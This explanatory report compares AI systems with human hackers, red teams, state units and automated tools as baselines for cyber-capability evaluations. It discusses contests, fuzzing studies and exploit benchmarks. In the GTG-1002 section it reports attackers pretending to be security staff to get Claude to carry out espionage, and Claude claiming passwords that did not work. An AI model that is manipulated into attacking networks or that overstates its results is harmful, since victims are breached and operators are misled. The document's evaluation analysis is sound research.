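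| Contest | AI entrant | Best AI result | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | Autonomous agents | 19 of 20 challenges, 20th place | 152 that solved anything |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | Autonomous agents | 20 of 62 challenges, 859th place | 8,129 registered |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | Agents with human oversight | 32 of 36 challenges | 958, the best of which solved all 36 |
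| Codegate final, July 2026 | One autonomous agent | 18th place | Finalists from a qualifying round |

Human teams that don't use AI are becoming hard to find. The organisers of DEF CON's 2026 contest penalised solutions by AI alone in the 686-team qualifying round but let the 12 finalists use AI without restriction, according to 이's *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had AI agents. The agents' registered accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but people can also use AI through their own accounts.

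Fifteen teams completed every challenge in that event, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours two years earlier. Hack The Box cautions that the challenges, entrants and tools all changed over that period, so the figures can't show how much AI helped. They do show evaluators how much a team baseline can change in two years.

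A few organisers still provide human-only results. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF, banned AI from the contest's latest final, which had ten teams. Such a final is a small but valuable baseline for unaided teams, particularly if an evaluator runs an AI system on the same challenges before anyone publishes the solutions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a similarly timed study, in which autonomous agents attempted a 24-hour campus contest while the human participants were still competing, although the humans had AI assistants.

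Contests on live systems are closer to an attacker's work. *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* (Metz) reports that in summer 2026 the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest on HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding flaws. Tenzai used AI models that anyone can download, and the networks belonged to banks, government agencies and other real organisations. Because Tenzai is a company, its win is evidence about people and AI working together. The contest also rewarded finding flaws across many organisations, whereas an attacker targeting one bank needs a way into that bank.

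### Cybench and the fastest human team

Contest organisers often record how quickly the first team solved each challenge. *Cybench* (2024) uses this first solve time to measure the difficulty of its 40 tasks, which come from four professional-level contests. The times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

The fastest of many teams is far quicker than a typical one. Suppose 100 teams attempt a challenge, with a median time of four hours and about two thirds of the teams taking between two and eight. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step doubles the time, the fastest team should take about 42 minutes. An AI system that took an hour would be faster than about 98% of such teams but slower than the first team to solve the challenge.

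The first solve time also depends on how many teams took part, so a popular contest produces shorter first solve times than an obscure one with identical challenges. If 1,000 teams of the same quality attempted that challenge, the fastest should need about 25 minutes. The baseline would be 17 minutes stricter, even though the challenge would be no easier and the typical team no better.

The effect reverses when evaluators use first solve times to measure the length of task an AI system can complete. In the original Cybench tests, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. With 100 teams and the same spread of times as in the example, a typical team would need about an hour for a task that the fastest team solved in 11 minutes. An evaluator who treated the first solve time as the typical human time would therefore greatly underestimate the model's time horizon.

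Team size also makes contest times harder to interpret. If four people work together on a challenge for an hour, the contest clock shows one hour, but they have done four hours of work. The clock may also include time before anyone started on the challenge. Hack The Box excludes that time by timing participants from when they first open a challenge's files until they submit the flag, and it uses the median participant. Petrov and Volkov used these times to estimate that the agents in Cyber Apocalypse could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. When they varied how many of the top teams counted as experts, the estimate changed but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

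A model gets credit on Cybench for solving a task however long the first human team took, so a high score doesn't mean that the model beats the fastest teams. The best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a review by a company that tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI. To compare speeds, an evaluator would also have to record the model's time on each task.

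Human speed is also an imperfect guide to which tasks a model will find hard. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers one of Meta's models, notes that Cybench's difficulty labels don't always match how models perform. Its tests gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. By the pooling formula, a model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts would pass such a test 65% of the time. The first human team to solve a task has usually made failed attempts too, but the time spent on them counts towards its result.

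### Why there are few measurements of commercial red teams

A commercial red team would be a better comparator than a contest team for most cyber thresholds, because its members already work together and attack networks rather than puzzles. But its clients pay for a list of weaknesses to fix. They have little reason to pay for a careful record of how many hours each weakness took to find or how many leads failed, and they have good reason to keep the results secret.

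Even if clients published everything, the results would be hard to compare. Each team attacks a different network under different rules, and some clients forbid methods that a criminal would use, such as deceiving staff. A team that finds nothing in a month may be weak or may have faced excellent defenders.

Evaluators could compare an AI system with organised teams by hiring several teams to attack identical copies of a cyber range, but this would be expensive. A team of ten working full-time for three months puts in about 5,000 hours, which would cost $300,000 before overheads at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for professionals in the ARTEMIS contest. Five teams would cost $1.5 million and produce only five results.

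A security company also risks embarrassment if an AI system beats it in public. Companies that sell AI hackers are similarly reluctant to compete publicly. Palisade invited nine of them to its March 2025 contest and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited did enter. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies either have customers who don't need public proof or build their reputations elsewhere. Evaluators could offer red teams anonymity, which would reduce this risk without making the results less useful.

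A cheaper design would have two or three established teams each attack a range for a week. This would give too little data to estimate how much red teams vary, but it would show whether an AI system's result was roughly comparable to a real team's, which a contest ranking or one expert's estimate cannot show.

### Should cooperating copies count as a team?

An AI system can consist of many copies of a model that divide a task, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Comparing such a group with one professional might seem unfair, while comparing it with a team might seem to treat each copy as a person.

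The threshold should determine the comparator, however many copies of the AI system are running, because a developer or attacker can turn one copy into five by changing a line in the scaffold. If the threshold refers to an individual professional and one criminal could easily run 50 copies, the evaluator should test all 50 together against one professional, because the criminal's victims would face all of them at once. For a threshold that refers to an organised team, the evaluator should compare the same 50 copies with a team.

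Testing only a single copy of a model can greatly underestimate its capability. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. Yan reports that a scaffold in which one agent supervised teams of specialists succeeded on 13% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 2.5% for a simpler agent built on the same model. In another scaffold, Incalmo, one model plans an attack and specialised agents carry out each step. Claude Sonnet 4 reached important data on 37 of 40 simulated networks with Incalmo, compared with three with the best previous system. Incalmo also kept track of the network for the model, so division of labour accounts for only part of the improvement.

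However, 50 copies of a model are not equivalent to 50 people, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Another hundred copies of GPT-5 working separately would probably also have failed the tasks that it always failed in METR's tests. Mixing models can help. Include Security describes a contest-winning team that ran several models in parallel, some quick and others slower but better at reasoning. A coordinating model passed useful discoveries to any agent that got stuck.

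The ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, is a similar case. OpenAI's entry for the 2025 finals, an ensemble of general reasoning models, solved all twelve problems, which would have won, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The contest is for teams, so it would be odd to dismiss the result because OpenAI used several models, or to conclude from it that one of the models equals one student.

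Cost is a fairer basis for comparison than the number of copies of the AI system. If a red team costs $300,000, an evaluator can measure what the AI system achieves with the same budget, range and deadline. Google DeepMind's threshold on replacing research teams already specifies comparable costs. The evaluator should also report what a single copy achieved, because a model that can match a team without cooperation between copies will be much easier to misuse.

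### RAND's five levels of attacker

No published test compares an AI system with a state unit. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the most useful description of what such a comparison would involve, in a scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reused. The scale has five levels of operational capacity (OC), and each level describes the largest operation it includes.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing resources |
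|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
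| OC4, standard state operation | 100, from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state help |

Budgets can be a misleading way to compare a criminal group with a state unit, because OC3 and OC4 both have $100,000 per person. A standard state operation (OC4) has no more money for each member than a well-funded criminal one (OC3), and has to make it last longer. Its main advantages are its size and what it has before the operation starts. At OC5, the budget rises to $1 million per person.

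The budgets also leave out earlier investments. RAND points out that a state can reuse its tools, so another operation costs it much less than starting from nothing. Suppose a unit spends $500,000 developing a way to break into a web browser and uses it in five operations. The development cost is $100,000 per operation, and a sixth operation would add no development cost. An AI system with a budget of $10 million but no existing tools therefore doesn't have the resources of an OC4 operation.

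RAND's experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Some thought the protections RAND recommends against criminal groups would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These experts had far more relevant knowledge than most AI evaluators, so an evaluator's confident statement that a model is "at state level" deserves some suspicion.

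The public record is also biased. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years and that many never become public. An evaluator who built a baseline from known operations would be using only those that someone eventually discovered.

### What a test cannot reproduce

Of the 38 ways to steal an AI model that RAND lists, eight are probably feasible only for states. Some of a state's methods have little to do with computers, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting its own candidate hired. An ordinary cyber range can't test these methods because it has no employees to recruit. When RAND consulted experts again for its 2026 report on protecting research secrets, they consistently treated human sources as the most important threat.

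An evaluator can simulate the result of recruiting an informant by giving the AI system a working password. This is a useful test of what the system can do with an informant's help, but it does not show whether the system could have found one. The evaluator can simulate a stockpile of exploits in the same way. If an AI system fails by itself but succeeds when given a zero-day, it would be dangerous in the hands of any group that already has zero-days.

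Infrastructure and legal cover are harder to simulate. A state may intercept communications as they pass through its territory, or get help from a company that supplies its target. Such access can take decades to build, and a test on one isolated network cannot reproduce it.

Patience is also difficult to test, in this case because of the time required. A state unit can enter a network, do nothing for a year and act when the target matters most. An AI system might also be able to wait, but its developer would probably have replaced the model by the end of a year-long test. Evaluators can shorten the test by skipping the quiet periods, which would show whether the model can resume an operation from its notes but not whether it would have stayed hidden.

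A test also removes the consequences of getting caught. A state unit that triggers an alarm may lose an exploit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, reveal its other operations or start a diplomatic crisis, so it may give up on an attack it could have completed. RAND accounts for this by including the attacker's willingness to proceed in its estimates of what is feasible. An AI system in a test faces none of these risks, and can try a hundred methods likely to trigger alarms until one works. Evaluators can reduce this advantage by ending an attempt at the first alarm or subtracting points for each one.

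Strict penalties for detection suit a test of espionage, where secrecy is essential, but not a test of sabotage by an attacker who doesn't fear retaliation.

### GTG-1002: how much a state-linked operation gave to AI

A real operation can show which parts of a state unit's work AI already does. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, says more cautiously that the group has a "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

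The attackers built a system that divided the attack among copies of Claude working through the coding tool Claude Code. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People still chose the targets, built the system and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to be employees of legitimate security companies. During the attacks, they decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords on particularly sensitive systems and made the final decisions about what data to take.

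These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. When Claude extracted data from a database, it worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. On these figures, one operator could have supervised roughly 20 such tasks at once.

#### What 80–90% means

The percentage indicates how much more a state unit could do with Claude, not how close Claude came to replacing the unit. Suppose a campaign would take people 1,000 hours without AI. If AI did 90% of the work, they would need only 100 hours, so they could run ten campaigns in the time one used to take. If it did 80%, they could run five. But a group that had the same AI but not those people might complete no campaigns at all, if the remaining work included decisions the group couldn't make.

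Anthropic bases its estimate partly on the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each step. Speed is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but ordinary scanners are fast too. Counting requests would also give more weight to repetitive searching than to choosing a target, which takes one instruction.

Claude made mistakes that a competent team would have noticed. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude provided the parallel work and some of the specialisation that a team adds to one expert, but people still had to do much of the review.

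Sceptics of the 80–90% figure include the security entrepreneur Dan Tentler, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The sceptics reasonably question the exact percentage, because outsiders can't check it without the underlying records. Their case against the broader finding is weaker. Irregular also says that AI greatly increased what a skilled team could do in the campaign, with people responsible for targets, checking and key decisions. However, Irregular works with Anthropic and drew on its account, so this is only limited support.

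Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't establish that, because the people behind it were well resourced and professionally coordinated. But the suggestion is more plausible because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools and developed little malware of their own. Most of their development work went into connecting these tools to Claude. A criminal group could do the same without secret exploits.

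GTG-1002 is a weak baseline for state units because the campaign, at least in the parts that Anthropic could see, used few of the resources that separate OC4 from OC3 on RAND's scale. An AI system that repeated everything Claude did would have matched the routine labour of a state-linked group, but not what that group, or a more capable one, could do against a target that resisted ordinary tools. No one outside the group knows how many of the 30 targets it would have breached without AI.

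The campaign is also more than a year old, and its division of labour between people and AI is out of date. The July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face without a person choosing the target or approving the exploitation. The jobs that people kept in 2025 reflect how far the attackers trusted Claude at the time, and are no longer a reliable guide to what AI systems can do.

### Defensible proxies for a state unit

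Evaluators can't put a state unit in a test, so they have to use a substitute and be clear about what it leaves out. The possible substitutes differ in which part of a state's strength they represent.

| Proxy | What it can represent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Former government operators working as a team | Skill and methods | They no longer have the state's tools or access |
| A copy of a network that a state once breached | A task that a state unit completed | The copy may omit defenders, and the original cost is unknown |
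| A range that several organised teams failed to breach | Ability beyond those teams | The gap between the teams and a state is unknown |
| Experts' estimates of people, time and money | The size of the whole operation | Experts disagree most about states |
| A winning contest team | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | No stealth, human sources or long campaign |

Former government operators are probably the best comparison for a state unit's skill. An evaluator could give them and the AI system the same zero-day, the same stolen password and the same network with active defenders. The test would then reflect some of a state's resources as well as the skill of its people. The operators might have to avoid secret methods, so their result would be a lower bound on what their old unit could do.

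Copies of real targets are attractive because success against them sounds impressive. Yan describes the MHBench benchmark, which includes a 50-machine imitation of the network at Equifax, the American credit agency that attackers breached in 2017. US prosecutors have charged members of China's military with that attack. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached critical data on the imitation network with Incalmo's help. This does not show that the model matched a Chinese military unit, because the test reproduced the network's layout and some of its weaknesses but not the full operation. Later that year, GTG-1002 was still checking a Claude model's passwords.

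Scenarios that combine features of several real attacks avoid some of this problem, because a model can't simply follow the published history of one attack. Irregular has built a private set of these scenarios, described in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, that require a model to link many tasks into a complete operation. They would be a stronger proxy if Irregular also had experienced teams attempt them, since a scenario can resemble a state attack without being as difficult.

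A range that several organised teams have failed to breach gives the clearest result. If three good red teams each spend a month on it without success and an AI system breaches it, the evaluator can report that the system outperformed organised teams on that range. To say that the system reached OC4, the evaluator would also need evidence that a standard state operation could breach the range and that the system's success didn't depend on some peculiarity of the model.

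Governments could provide a better comparison, because they know what their own units have achieved and what it cost. An agency could test a model on a network its staff had already attacked and tell the developer only whether the model did better or worse than the staff had. The developer would have to trust a result it couldn't check, and the agency might not want to reveal even that result.

Without such help, a developer shouldn't delay its strictest safeguards until it has proof that a model has matched a state. It could instead apply them once a model outperforms strong organised teams on a defended range, and require better evidence before relaxing them. This might impose some safeguards too early, but nobody outside a government can currently compare a model with a state.

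## Comparing an AI system with existing automated tools

Automated tools are much easier to test than a state cyber unit. Many scanners and fuzzers are free, and an evaluator can run them repeatedly without hiring anyone. But a tool's results depend on who configured it, how long it ran and which flaws it had to find, so the same fuzzer can perform badly in one study and well in another.

### What automation could already do

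Existing tools need no guidance once they start, but people have to do part of the work beforehand.

| Tool | What it does by itself | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Checks systems or code for signs of known kinds of flaw | The rules, and a check of each warning |
| Exploit framework | Carries out a ready-made attack | The attack, and usually the choice of target |
| Fuzzer | Feeds a program random or mutated input until it fails | A way to feed in the input, and a judgement on whether the failure matters |
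| Attack-emulation software | Runs a scripted series of known attack steps to test a network's defences | The script |
| Worm | Breaks into a machine, copies itself there and repeats | Every method of breaking in |

Worms come closest to what an autonomy threshold describes. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through flaws in common software and weak passwords. Within a day it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris apparently didn't intend to damage them, but a design mistake let copies accumulate on a machine until it was too slow to use.

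NotPetya did far more harm, which the White House put at about $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. After its release, it needed no human direction. It spread using exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency and passwords collected from infected machines, and it soon disabled companies far outside Ukraine.

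Computer worms caused severe harm without a person guiding each step before frontier AI existed. But they couldn't adapt. They used only the methods programmed into them, so a machine without the corresponding weaknesses was safe from them. An AI system that can work out a different way into each machine doesn't have that limit. Evaluators can check for this ability by running attack-emulation software on the same cyber range as the model. If a fixed script also completes the attack, the model's success there is not evidence of a new ability.

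Software could also find unknown flaws by itself before large language models existed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 in which autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes an entry in a later DARPA contest, these earlier systems used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution (calculating which inputs lead a program down a given path). But they worked on simplified programs in an artificial environment, so their success didn't show that they could do the same with ordinary software.

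### Finding more, or finding the same for less

An AI system can improve on a tool by succeeding where the tool fails, or by doing the same work more cheaply or on more targets. Total scores may not show which it has done. Suppose a fuzzer finds 10 of 20 flaws and an AI system finds 12. If the 12 include all 10 of the fuzzer's, the AI system adds only 2. If they include only 2 of the fuzzer's, it adds 10, and an attacker who runs both finds all 20. Evaluators should therefore report how many of the AI system's flaws the tool missed. Amazon's threshold requires a similar comparison.

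The result also depends on which stage of an attack the evaluator tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. Fuzzers can find flaws, but they usually stop when the program crashes. Exploit frameworks need an attack that somebody has already written. Common tools do little to turn a new flaw into a working attack, so almost any success at that stage will beat them, and people are a more informative baseline for it.

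### GPT-4 against ZAP and Metasploit

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, the web application scanner ZAP and the exploit framework Metasploit on 15 publicly known flaws in real systems. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts each, while the tools found or exploited none.

The comparison heavily favoured GPT-4, which had the public description of each flaw and exploited only one without the descriptions. A scanner has to find flaws without such help, so the fairer result is one against zero. Several of the flaws were in software that ZAP and Metasploit can't test, such as Python packages, but Fang and colleagues counted them in the tools' score of zero. Metasploit also can't exploit a flaw until somebody has written the attack. If it had contained a working attack for all 15 flaws, it would presumably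 have exploited most of them at almost no cost.

Fang and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could sometimes do the work of the person who writes an attack for a framework to run. Each attempt cost $3.52 and 40% succeeded, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. They estimated that a professional would take half an hour and cost $25. The saving matters most after a flaw is published and before the patch is installed, when a framework may not yet include an attack for it.

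### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

In October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's security research team, then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, to check whether it would have found the flaw. AFL didn't find it in 150 CPU-hours, equivalent to one processor core running for 150 hours. Adding relevant keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't make the flaw easy to find.

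An AI system found a flaw in SQLite that fuzzers had missed, even though SQLite's developers and Google had been fuzzing the program for years. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the existing fuzzing setups weren't testing the flawed code. One left out the component that contained the flaw, and the other used an older version that didn't have it.

Project Zero's own test was fairer, but AFL is poorly suited to database queries, since random changes to a query usually make it invalid. Big Sleep also began from a recent change to SQLite's code and looked for related mistakes, which is much easier than searching the whole program. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent at finding flaws.

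The 150-hour AFL run was also cheap. At the price paid in a later study of Java fuzzing, about five cents per CPU-hour, it would have cost about $8.

### Mythos Preview and years of fuzzing

Anthropic has since tested its models on software that fuzzers had already searched thoroughly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. The models made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds in data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

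Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all ten in fully patched software. The fuzzers had already had years to search these projects, so this is good evidence that the model finds flaws that existing fuzzing misses. It doesn't show how many more flaws a fuzzer would have found with the same additional spending.

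A well-known example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. VentureBeat reports that fuzzers had run the relevant code five million times without triggering it. The flaw appears only when a single frame is divided into tens of thousands of pieces, and ordinary video has a handful, so running the code wasn't enough to expose it. A model that reads the code can notice the assumption that no frame will have that many pieces, while a fuzzer would have to produce such a frame by chance.

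Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs that found this flaw and several others in FFmpeg. At five cents per CPU-hour, the same money would pay for about 22 years of fuzzing on one core. That much fuzzing might still have missed the flaw, but an evaluator who wants to claim that the model outperforms a fuzzer at equal cost has to try it. The model's cost should include every run in the search. In a similar search of the OpenBSD operating system, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed.

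A flaw that every fuzzer missed also isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working attack. Their results on writing exploits, which ordinary fuzzers and scanners don't attempt, are more worrying. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

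Later searches have been larger. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) puts the cost of an OpenAI run that found 948 flaws in Linux at about $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw could give a user with limited rights more control over the machine. Developers have fuzzed the core of Linux continuously for years, so a model that finds this many flaws there is clearly doing something that fuzzers were not. It is harder to say how much of the total is due to the model and how much to the money. Epoch AI raises the same problem with the surge in serious flaws reported after Mythos Preview's release, which coincided with a programme offering up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

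### A test with equal spending

Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the spending problem directly in a controlled study of Java software, *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*. They assembled 54 flaws of 12 types from 22 projects and compared Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer, with Gondar, a hybrid in which AI agents work with Jazzer. The agents write inputs intended to reach a vulnerable piece of code and then exploit it, and they exchange promising inputs with the fuzzer.

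The processor figures in the table are for each of the 53 test setups.

| System | Flaws exploited, of 54 | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Jazzer, told where the flaws were | 12 | $98 | $8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without a fuzzer, told where the flaws were | 16 | $117 | $7 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |
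| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

Spending 33 times as much on the fuzzer Jazzer did not improve its results. In the larger run, Jazzer never reached the vulnerable code for 25 of the flaws, and it reached the code for another 21 but failed to exploit them. Exploiting most of those 21 required input with a particular meaning or structure, such as a valid archive file containing a harmful path. On half of the targets, Jazzer reached nearly all of its final code coverage within 15 minutes.

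Gondar with GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, found more than four times as many flaws as the large Jazzer run for about an eighth of the money. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it found six more, at an additional cost of $443 each. An attacker who could use any flaw would therefore choose GLM-5, but one who needs a flaw in a particular program might pay for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The study has some weaknesses as a baseline. Fleischer and colleagues built both Gondar and the set of flaws. They planted 15 of the flaws themselves, and took 20 from a contest for which they had designed an earlier version of Gondar. The other 19 came from public records, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. The models are also no longer the strongest available. None of this seems likely to explain a gap of 8 to 41, but the gap might be much smaller in another programming language.

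### When the fuzzer is part of the system

Results can be very different in C, the language of many operating systems and network programs, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' autonomous systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws, most of them planted by the organisers, in real open-source projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. Every team combined models with fuzzers.

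Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran ordinary fuzzers on the contest's 63 scored flaws, using 16 cores for up to six hours on each test setup. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. A model could therefore seem to add much more to fuzzing in an evaluation limited to Java than in one limited to C.

DARPA reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. Zhang and colleagues count 22 that the ordinary fuzzers had not found. A fuzzer alone could find the other 32, or 59% of those found, so it would be misleading to describe the 86% as the ability of the AI models. For 15 of the 22, the systems also received a recent change to the code that contained the flaw, much as Google had given Big Sleep a place to start.

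The team ranking is even less informative about the models. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability. Several systems largely stopped working partway through, perhaps because one project took up about a terabyte of disk space. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used models only in supporting roles. It earned the second-highest score for finding flaws but came sixth overall, largely because a software bug lost it most of its points for patches. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have come in the top three.

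The teams' spending also suggests that much of the work wasn't done by models. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on models and the rest on computing.

To separate the contributions, an evaluator can run the tool alone, the model alone and the two together:

*gain from the model = result of both together − result of the tool alone*

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest of Gondar to Jazzer raised the number of Java flaws exploited from 8 to 41, a gain of 33. The same subtraction for Jazzer gives 41 − 16 = 25, a rougher figure because the model working without a fuzzer had been told where to look. The two gains add up to 58, more than the 41 flaws exploited, because some flaws needed both. The gains therefore can't be shares of the credit. Team Atlanta, the contest winners who built Gondar, explain in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*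 that seven of the flaws needed the agents and the fuzzer to cooperate. For one of them, an agent produced an archive file that was almost right, and Jazzer altered it until it worked.

The gain from the model is the more useful figure for a capability threshold, because an attacker can already download a fuzzer for free and the danger depends on what the model adds to it. Evaluators should also let the model use ordinary tools. Anyone who can install software could give it those tools, so a model tested without them may look safer than it would be in practice.

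A hybrid can also miss flaws that the tool finds alone. Team Atlanta report that Gondar exploited 35 of the 46 flaws that Jazzer missed. No version of Gondar exploited more than 41 flaws in total, so it must have missed at least two of the eight that Jazzer found alone, even though Jazzer was running inside it. Fuzzing is partly random, and the agents may have steered the fuzzer away from inputs it would otherwise have tried. Running each system several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

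Newer hybrids need the same comparison. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that a system of that name found 36 of 40 flaws from the contest's final. If those are the 40 flaws in C, ordinary fuzzing had already found 30 of them. The system also found 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed 26 of these flaws. This is better evidence that the models contribute something.

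### Configuration, false alarms and the choice of flaws

Scanners often do badly in these studies because nobody has configured them for the task. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares a language model with the free version of Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns. On four website plugins with known flaws, the model found three of the four flaws and Semgrep found none. But Semgrep used standard rules, and the paper acknowledges that custom rules might have done better. Four flaws are also too few to estimate how often either tool would succeed.

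Whether it is fair to test a scanner with its default settings depends on the attacker. Someone attacking thousands of websites at random may well use those settings, while a skilled team would write rules for its target. Evaluators can test both the default and customised versions, and include the time experts spend on customisation in the tool's cost. They should also put roughly equal effort into the model and the scanner. If they spend three weeks improving the model's scaffold and ten minutes installing the scanner, the results will mostly reflect that difference in effort.

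False alarms can make a scanner look better than it is. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), people checked 1,080 pieces of AI-written code and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep's reports matched the human verdict 65% of the time, and reports from CodeQL, a similar tool, matched it 61% of the time. Declaring every piece secure would have been right as often as CodeQL was.

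Models produce false alarms too. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). That rate may not hold for the other 21,119, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. Until somebody checks the rest, it is safer to compare a tool's results with the 1,726 confirmed flaws than with all 23,019.

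Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by counting only flaws that come with proof, such as an input that makes the program crash. Fuzzers normally produce such an input. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of check, and all 112 flaws from Opus 4.6 that they sent to Firefox's developers were real. This check works less well for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website that shows one customer another's records.

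The choice of flaws can determine whether a fuzzer or a model does better in a comparison. Developers have already fixed most of the flaws that fuzzers can easily find in OSS-Fuzz projects, so a new fuzzing run would find little there even if fuzzers and models were equally good overall. The AFL test on SQLite had a similar bias because Google chose the flaw after its agent had found it. Testing a model on flaws that fuzzers had discovered could bias the result in the fuzzers' favor.

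The bias can also work against a model. Developers had already used several AI scanners on curl, a program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview examined it. Epoch AI reports that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had probably found the easier flaws already, so this result doesn't show that the model is bad at finding flaws, just as the FFmpeg case doesn't show that fuzzers are useless. Those AI tools are also becoming part of the existing tools that evaluators compare new models against.

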